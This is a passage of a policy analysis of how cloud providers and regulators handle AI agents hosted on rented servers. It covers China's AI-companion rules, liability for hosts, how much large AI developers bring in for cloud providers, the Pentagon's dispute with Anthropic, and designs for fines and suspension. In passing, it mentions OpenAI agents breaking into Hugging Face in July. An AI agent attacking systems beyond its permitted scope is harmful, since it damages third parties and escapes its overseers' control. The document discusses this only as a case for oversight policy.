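Providers behaved very differently in July, when rules took effect for humanlike AI services, meaning AI companions and others that offer emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that a provider must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Providers must also verify users' ages and offer a restricted mode for minors, and they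 must not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

The rules exempt workplace assistants, but ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew all user-built agents from their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Users had created these agents by giving the chatbot a role and a set of instructions. The withdrawal covered virtual girlfriends and also work tools, such as an agent that helped a wholesaler word its payment reminders.

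These agents ran entirely on the companies' own systems, so the companies could have read the instructions and sorted them. If a chatbot had ten million user-built agents and each took two minutes to review, the work would take about 333,000 hours, or a year for some 170 people. ByteDance and Alibaba could afford to hire that many, and software could handle the easy cases. But users can edit an agent after it has passed review, or steer a harmless one into a romance, so the company would have to keep checking.

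Some analysts thought the rules also gave the companies an excuse to drop a weak business. If so, closing the feature was only partly over-blocking. It removed lawful uses, but if the companies would have closed it anyway, the rules affected little more than the timing.

The two explanations are compatible. A feature that earned little would be the first to go when the rules made it more expensive to run, like the low-margin customers in the penalty model. The rules probably prompted the withdrawal, and weak earnings probably led the companies to close the whole feature instead of sorting out which agents to keep. Usage and revenue figures from before July could test this, as could a decision by either company to bring back only workplace agents.

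ByteDance and Alibaba were promoting OpenClaw in the same year. They kept the agents that brought in server rent and model fees, and on which the March guidance imposed no binding duties, while giving up those that apparently earned little and had come under detailed rules. Because both the earnings and the rules differed, the comparison can't show which mattered more to the companies' decisions.

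The harm was probably modest for many users. Someone with a simple writing assistant could paste the same instructions into an ordinary chat. People who had shared an agent with others or built up a long history with it lost more, and switching to the other big chatbot would not have helped them because both had closed the feature.

### Liability for agents on a rented server

A Supreme People's Court opinion bases AI providers' liability on fault, much like the negligence rule described earlier. It leaves open how much care a company owes when it only rents out the server.

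A Chinese court faced a similar question over ordinary hosting. A game developer complained to Alibaba Cloud that a customer was running a pirated copy of its game on a rented server, and a lower court ordered Alibaba Cloud to pay about 260,000 yuan. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court reversed that decision in 2019. It reasoned that a company renting out servers cannot easily control specific content on them, that shutting down a server could be too drastic a response to a complaint, and that forwarding the complaint to the customer could be enough.

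That approach would protect the wholesaler from a competitor's false accusation. The Civil Code also helps, because it makes people who send mistaken complaints liable for the damage they cause. But the approach works badly against fraud, since forwarding a complaint to the fraudster only warns them to move the agent. The Code lets the "necessary measures" vary with the evidence and the type of service, so a court could expect faster action against a server attacking a hospital than against one hosting a pirated game.

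Companies that do more than rent out a server would probably have to take more care. Baidu runs the agent for DuClaw's customers and could pause it without affecting anything else they own. A provider that supplies a one-click copy of OpenClaw falls between a company that only rents out servers and one that runs the agent, because it chose the software and its settings. Free installation may have increased the cloud companies' legal exposure as well as their sales. Huawei's notice might help it by showing that it warned the customer, but such a warning is a weak defense against a claim by a third party whom the agent has harmed.

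Voluntary guidance could also gain legal force this way. A judge deciding whether a provider was careless may ask whether it followed the advice of the national cybersecurity centre or the July practice guide. If courts did so regularly, the three requests would become a minimum standard without any new law, but a provider could meet that standard and still host a fraudster.

Criminal liability is another risk, and JunHe examines it for developers, service providers and users of OpenClaw. The offence of supporting online crime expressly includes server hosting, but it applies only if the provider knows about the crime. Like the European safe harbour, this requirement gives hosts an incentive not to look for crime.

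### How much depends on the Chinese state

The Chinese state can influence these companies without passing a law. It owns China Telecom and many of the large customers that cloud companies compete for. In late April it blocked a foreign acquisition of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The notices to banks became public only because people who knew about them spoke to reporters, so a private telephone call to a cloud company might never be discovered.

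This makes the providers' behaviour difficult to interpret. Chinese companies kept promoting agents after official warnings, but the same state was setting targets for the adoption of agents, so the companies may have been following its wishes rather than resisting them. Their behaviour therefore may not show that companies in countries with weaker governments would be even less restrained. The companies behind Doubao and Qwen may have removed exempt agents because they expected regulators to dislike them anyway, whereas an American or European company might have relied on the exemption.

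China's biggest cloud companies are also unusual in selling servers, models and popular apps, so they can earn money from an agent in several ways. American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies hardly affect this business, because an OpenClaw server doesn't need those chips.

The pattern from March depends least on these peculiarities. Banks and ministries had to keep an agent off their office computers, while the companies selling it to everyone else faced no new penalty and kept selling it. A European government that barred its own staff from using an agent would leave cloud providers with much the same incentives. China's experience shows little about how providers would respond to a binding duty to check or stop agents on ordinary servers, because China did not impose one in 2026.

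## How large customers change the outcome

A cloud provider that shuts down the wholesaler's server loses $6 a month, but one that shuts down OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among the cloud industry's largest customers, could lose billions of dollars. Agents on many other companies' servers would also lose access to the models they use. Both developers also run their own agents, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. A duty to check, restrict or suspend customers therefore has to work even when the provider has a strong financial reason to keep the customer.

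### What a few customers bring in

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. The figure comes from Microsoft's quarterly filing and is more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). In the financial year to June, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, and it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). These sums include a share of OpenAI's sales, so the hosting business alone is smaller. OpenAI plans to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, although the relationship has become less exclusive (24matins, 2026, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*).

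For other providers, the best guide is often the backlog, which is contracted revenue the provider has yet to earn. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon at $110.0 billion and Amazon Web Services' backlog at roughly $578 billion. Anthropic therefore accounts for about 19 per cent of the backlog, and OpenAI also buys from Amazon.

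Oracle's backlog reached $664 billion in September, according to Insider Monkey's *Oracle (ORCL) Reports a $664 Billion Backlog* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle. That contract would make up 45 per cent of the backlog if all of it is still included.

| Cloud provider | Large customer | Share | What the share measures |
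|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 11% | Revenue, July to September 2026 |
| Amazon Web Services | Anthropic | 19% | Backlog, 30 September 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | About 15% | Average yearly minimum against the current pace of cloud revenue (estimate) |
| Oracle | OpenAI | Up to 45% | Backlog, if the reported contract is intact (estimate) |
| CoreWeave | Microsoft | 62% | Revenue in 2024 |

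The Google estimate spreads Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum evenly over the contract, at about $16.5 billion a year, and compares that with Google's 16 per cent share of the $168 billion quarterly cloud market. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise. The CoreWeave figure comes from the company's disclosures before its 2025 share sale. CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta. Its biggest customer in 2024 was another cloud provider that needed more chips.

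Large customers put different kinds of pressure on a provider depending on whether their revenue is already coming in or only promised. Losing OpenAI would noticeably reduce Microsoft's revenue the next quarter. Losing a customer from its backlog of signed contracts would hurt Oracle mainly because it is building data centres, partly with borrowed money, for contracts that have barely begun.

### Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers

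Large customers also depend on their cloud providers. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 by filing a prospectus known as an S-1. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has pledged at least $389.9 billion for computing power to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX's AI business and Microsoft. Anthropic owes much of that even if it does not use the capacity. A week later, it filed an amendment that put all its commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

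The exit terms matter most for a provider that might have to suspend this customer. Sean lists them:

| Provider | Minimum | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |

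Anthropic told investors that its relationship with these three companies is "multifaceted and complex" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They supply its computers, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned that they could put their own needs first when computing power is scarce and learn things about its business that help them compete.

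Anthropic has tried to spread the risk. Its software can move work between chips from different makers and between cloud providers, and it has signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. An early agreement for SpaceX's Colossus machines, worth up to $45 billion, let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer, but distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that is powered, permitted and running. Anthropic can switch providers quickly only if another has working machines to spare. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

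### Shares in the customer

Cloud providers also own stakes in the companies they would have to police. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon held $74.2 billion of Anthropic's notes and non-voting stock. Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic could influence it more than Anthropic's hosting payments do. Those payments come to at least $11 billion or so a year, or about $30 million a day. If news of a suspension cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, Amazon's stake would lose $742 million, about as much as Anthropic pays in 25 days. Amazon's stake also gives it a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin Anthropic, so ownership is not always a reason for leniency. But it is probably a reason to raise problems privately rather than suspend Anthropic publicly.

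Owning shares in Anthropic does not give these providers control over how it runs its agents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its Class N shares have no votes and that their holders are mainly "strategic business partners". Anthropic's founders and a trust set up to protect its public mission hold most of the power over its board.

### Neoclouds under strain

A neocloud with large debts and one dominant customer has much less freedom than Amazon. On 25 October, Elon Musk claimed that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres (Wheatley, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up*). SpaceX, which Musk runs, had just borrowed $40 billion for chips.

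Musk had an interest in saying this, since SpaceX competes with the neoclouds in renting out computing power. But investors had the same worry. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes a week in which they were concerned about how much debt these young companies were taking on.

A neocloud that needs a customer's payments to cover its interest will find it hard to suspend that customer. If weak companies close or merge, the survivors may be easier to regulate and less dependent on any one contract. While that is happening, though, the most indebted hosts will probably be the most lenient with customers who break the rules.

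### Who pays for a rule

Economists often model a negotiation by adding up the two sides' outside options (what each would get without a deal), subtracting them from the value of the deal, and assuming that the two sides split the remaining gain equally:

provider's result = provider's outside option + ½ × (value of the deal − both outside options)

Suppose a hosting contract is worth $10 billion to the customer and the provider combined. Without it, the customer could get $4 billion elsewhere, and the provider could get $2 billion by renting the same machines to others. The gain from a deal is therefore $10 billion − $4 billion − $2 billion = $4 billion. Each side gets half of this gain on top of what it could get without the deal, so the provider ends up with $4 billion and the customer with $6 billion.

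Now a government requires the provider to check and monitor large customers, which costs 1. If the rule binds only this provider, the contract is worth 9 and the customer can still get 4 elsewhere. The gain falls to 3, so the provider gets 3.5 and the customer gets 5.5, and each pays half the cost.

If the rule binds every provider, the customer faces the same cost anywhere, so its outside option falls to 3. If the provider's outside option stays at 2, the gain from a deal is again 4. The provider gets 4, as it did before the rule. The customer gets 5, so it pays the whole cost.

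| Situation | Provider gets | Customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 6 |
| Rule binds this provider only | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Rule binds all providers | 4 | 5 |
| Rule binds all providers and also lowers this provider's outside option to 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| No rule, but this provider's outside option is 0 | 3 | 7 |

Coverage therefore determines who pays, at least while the provider's option stays at 2. That assumption is reasonable during a chip shortage, when other customers are waiting for the same machines. In a slack market, the replacement customers would also bargain over the cost of the rule, and the provider's option could fall to 1. The two sides would then share the cost again, as the fourth row shows.

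Limits that cover nearly every provider may achieve little. The value of a customer's outside option depends only on its best alternative, so a single exempt provider with enough good chips keeps that value at 4. The largest AI developers may have no such provider, because so few companies can supply hundreds of thousands of chips. A customer that needs eight chips has many alternatives, and a buyer of $6 servers has even more.

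The provider in the last row resembles an indebted neocloud. Even without a rule, it gets 3 instead of 4 because it has nothing to fall back on. A rule costing 1 that applied only to it would leave it with 2.5.

The wholesaler does not bargain, because $72 a year is too little to negotiate over. It accepts the provider's standard terms or goes elsewhere. Whether the rule covers every host still matters to it. If every host has to run a $20 check, hosts can raise their prices, but a host that runs the check alone will struggle to charge for it.

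### What the bargaining model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is the people an agent might harm. In the example, complying costs 1. If the provider and a large customer ignored the rule and faced an expected penalty of 0.2, they would save 0.8 together, or 0.4 each. Both can thus gain from a lenient reading of the law, while the victims of a forged invoice or a break-in have no part in the negotiation.

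The model also assumes the two sides are signing the contract today. Anthropic has already promised Amazon payments until 2036, so it cannot credibly threaten to move all its business over a new checking duty, but it can threaten to take additional business elsewhere. In the meantime, which side pays for a new rule depends on the contract's terms on changes in the law.

An equal split is only a convenient assumption. A customer with more patience or better information would get more than half. Large customers also buy from several providers, so losing one does them less harm. They can also lobby to change the rule, which the model treats as fixed.

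### What a large customer can ask for

Company filings show that large AI customers negotiate their own terms. The filings seldom show how those terms deal with suspension or monitoring, so part of the following table is inference.

| Advantage | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored terms | Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and some other customers stop it from selling certain services to named competitors | Such customers also negotiate the grounds on which a provider may suspend them |
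| Dedicated sites | Amazon built a large data-centre site in Indiana for Anthropic's work | The customer's own staff know far more than the provider about what runs there |
| Self-certification | Leading AI developers write their own safety frameworks and publish their own test results | A provider would accept these in place of its own checks |
| Slower suspension | In banking, Barclays dropped money-transfer companies that earned it little as a group | A provider would call a large customer first and give it time to fix the problem |
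| Exemptions | Microsoft, a seller as well as a user of AI, asked Congress to spare open-weight models from government testing | Providers and large customers would lobby together for favourable thresholds |

Some special treatment is sensible. If Amazon cut off Anthropic because one agent had attacked a hospital, it would also cut off hospitals that use Claude. A provider should try to stop only the one agent, which requires the customer's help because usually only the customer can tell its agents apart. Slower suspension becomes dangerous when the customer doesn't know it has a problem. During the Hugging Face attack, a provider that had called OpenAI and waited for it to investigate could have waited more than a week.

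A data centre built for one customer raises the more basic question of which company, if any, counts as the cloud provider. Forlini describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and then manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years. The partner would learn nothing from a customer check, because it built the site for Anthropic. Depending on its wording, a law on cloud providers might cover the partner, Anthropic as the host of its own customers' agents, or neither.

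Large customers are also easier to hold to account than small ones. They cannot hide behind a false name, as someone renting a $6 server can. Journalists, researchers and competitors watch them, and once their shares trade publicly they have to tell investors about serious risks. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its own safety policy, AI counts as dramatically speeding up research.

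A bad reputation could also cost an AI developer money quickly. Kahn notes that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many can leave with little or no notice. If those customers came to see Anthropic's agents as dangerous, its revenue could fall while it still had to pay its cloud providers. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to prevent incidents that its customers would hear about, but a weaker reason to report incidents that they would not otherwise discover.

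Large developers also employ safety staff, but they can misread an alert, as OpenAI's did in June. A cloud provider looking only at traffic and power use would probably have done worse. The provider is useful because it is a separate company, keeps records the customer can't alter, and can cut connections if the customer won't.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's cloud providers

Governments are large cloud customers too, and in 2026 the American government pressured Anthropic in a way that also involved the cloud providers hosting its models. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

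On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest customers.

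The formal notice in early March was narrower, and Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude in defence contracts. All three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude for other work. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. A federal judge in California blocked the designation later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

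The three companies expanded their business with Anthropic in the same period. According to Sean, Google signed its hosting contract in March and Amazon in April, so two of the largest commitments in the prospectus came a few weeks after the announcement.

Anthropic's size probably helped it keep its cloud providers, since a provider facing the same threat over a small customer might have closed the account without a legal review. But the providers also had a sound legal reason to keep serving Anthropic, because the formal designation did not require them to stop. They owned shares in the company, sold its models to their own customers, and had reason to fear similar treatment if the Pentagon could cut off a supplier so easily. We can't tell from this episode how much each motive mattered.

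A government can use its purchases to put pressure on cloud providers without passing a law about hosting. Defence contracts are worth a great deal to providers, so even a vague threat can make them reconsider serving a customer. The same method could push providers to refuse agents that the government dislikes for reasons unrelated to safety. The Information has also reported that the Pentagon's Emil Michael vowed to use export controls if AI developers do not cooperate with the government.

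### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, a few months after the Pentagon's announcement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this and the government's other interventions as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Four days after the Commerce Department's order, Roytburg (2026) told investors in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the government can shut the company down.

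The government dealt with Anthropic itself, so no cloud provider had to judge whether the company's models were dangerous. Anthropic's size did not protect it. But an order like this is a blunt way to limit agents, because it affects every agent that uses the models, however harmless its work. If the wholesaler's invoice agent had been using one of the two models, it would have had to switch to another.

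Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and it is unclear how quickly each removed the two models. On Bedrock, Amazon's model service, Amazon runs the models on machines it controls, so Anthropic cannot turn them off there as it can on its own service. If a future order named only the developer, its effect would depend on the developer's contract with the reseller and on how quickly the reseller acted. A clear law would name every company that runs a copy and give them all the same deadline.

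The withdrawal does not seem to have done lasting damage to Anthropic's business. According to Rijo's figures, its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. The two models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and Anthropic could still sell its others, so a longer order might have had a very different effect.

Long contracts also reduce what cloud providers lose when a government restricts a large customer. Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines, so a provider loses little at first. The provider risks more if it suspends the customer on its own judgement and a court later finds that it had no right to. Under the Amazon contract, a material breach that Amazon failed to fix would let Anthropic leave, which puts up to $110 billion at risk. The contracts may cover safety suspensions in detail, but if they do not,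 a provider has good reason to wait for an official order before suspending a customer.

### Larger penalties

A flat fine does not deter a provider from serving a customer worth far more than the fine. Lawmakers can tie the fine to the provider's turnover instead, as the EU does, but this works less well when one customer accounts for much of that turnover.

Suppose the maximum fine is a share *t* of the provider's yearly turnover, and one customer supplies a share *s* of it. Ignoring the chance that the provider escapes the fine, it exceeds a year's profit from the customer only if

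profit margin on that customer < t ÷ s

A fine set as a percentage of revenue deters a provider less the more it depends on one customer. OpenAI accounts for 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, so a 6 per cent fine would exceed Microsoft's profit from OpenAI if Microsoft keeps less than about 55 cents of each dollar OpenAI pays. Microsoft does not publish that margin, but the fine would be serious either way, at nearly $22 billion on the current pace of revenue. For a neocloud that gets 62 per cent of its revenue from one customer, the same fine would exceed the profit from that customer only if the margin were below about 10 per cent.

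A better formula for fines would include everything the provider earned from the customer while breaking the rule. The provider then couldn't profit from ignoring a violation, however much of its revenue came from that customer. But a heavily indebted neocloud might be unable to pay, and regulators might hesitate to bankrupt a host with thousands of other customers. A ban on taking new customers would be a more credible threat to such a company.

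### Duties on the customer

Governments can also regulate large customers directly. Anthropic and OpenAI are easy to identify and have assets, so the usual reason for regulating a host, that the wrongdoer is hard to find or cannot pay, does not apply to them. They also have logs and can stop a single agent without shutting down anyone else's.

In the bargaining example, a duty that costs the customer 1 wherever it buys computing power has the same effect as a rule binding all providers. The contract is worth 9, the customer's outside option is 3, and the provider still gets 4. The government can achieve this without covering every cloud provider, and the duty also applies in data centres the customer leases for itself, such as those of Anthropic Direct.

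A direct duty could require a large developer to keep logs that link each agent to the person or team running it, answer urgent complaints at any hour, and prove in drills that it can stop a group of agents. These requirements would have helped in July, when Hugging Face did not know whose agents it was fighting. Cloud providers should still keep their own usage records and be able to disconnect the customer's machines, because the requirements would not help if a developer concealed or misunderstood an incident.

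Foreign customers are harder to reach this way. A government may have little power over a developer abroad, even one that rents machines from a domestic provider. In that case, placing the duty on the provider remains more practical.

### Leaving suspension to a public body

A public body could decide when a provider must suspend a large customer. It would not lose revenue or shares by ordering a suspension, and it could send the same order to every provider the customer uses. Reaching every provider matters for Anthropic because its software can already move work from one cloud to another.

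Competition is another reason to keep the decision away from providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own models, so a power to suspend Anthropic on suspicion would let them hurt a rival, and a duty to inspect its work would let them see how it operates. Anthropic already worries about what its suppliers can learn. A regulator could receive the sensitive records and tell the provider only what action to take.

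A law should state that a provider does not breach its contract by obeying a public body's order to suspend service, so that the customer cannot use the suspension to escape a commitment worth $110 billion. The body could also order a partial suspension, such as freezing deliveries of new capacity, or disconnecting the machines running a particular experiment while leaving on those that answer the wholesaler's requests. In an emergency, the provider would still need to be able to cut off an attack in progress before receiving an order, for a day or so, while the body decided whether to continue the suspension.

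The Pentagon dispute shows the danger in this remedy. A government that buys AI and cloud services has commercial and political interests, and it could use a suspension power to punish a company that refused its terms. The body should be independent of the departments that buy these services. It should have to give written reasons for its orders, and a court should be able to overturn them within days. An official who can suspend the service of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts will also face intense lobbying from the company and its cloud providers.
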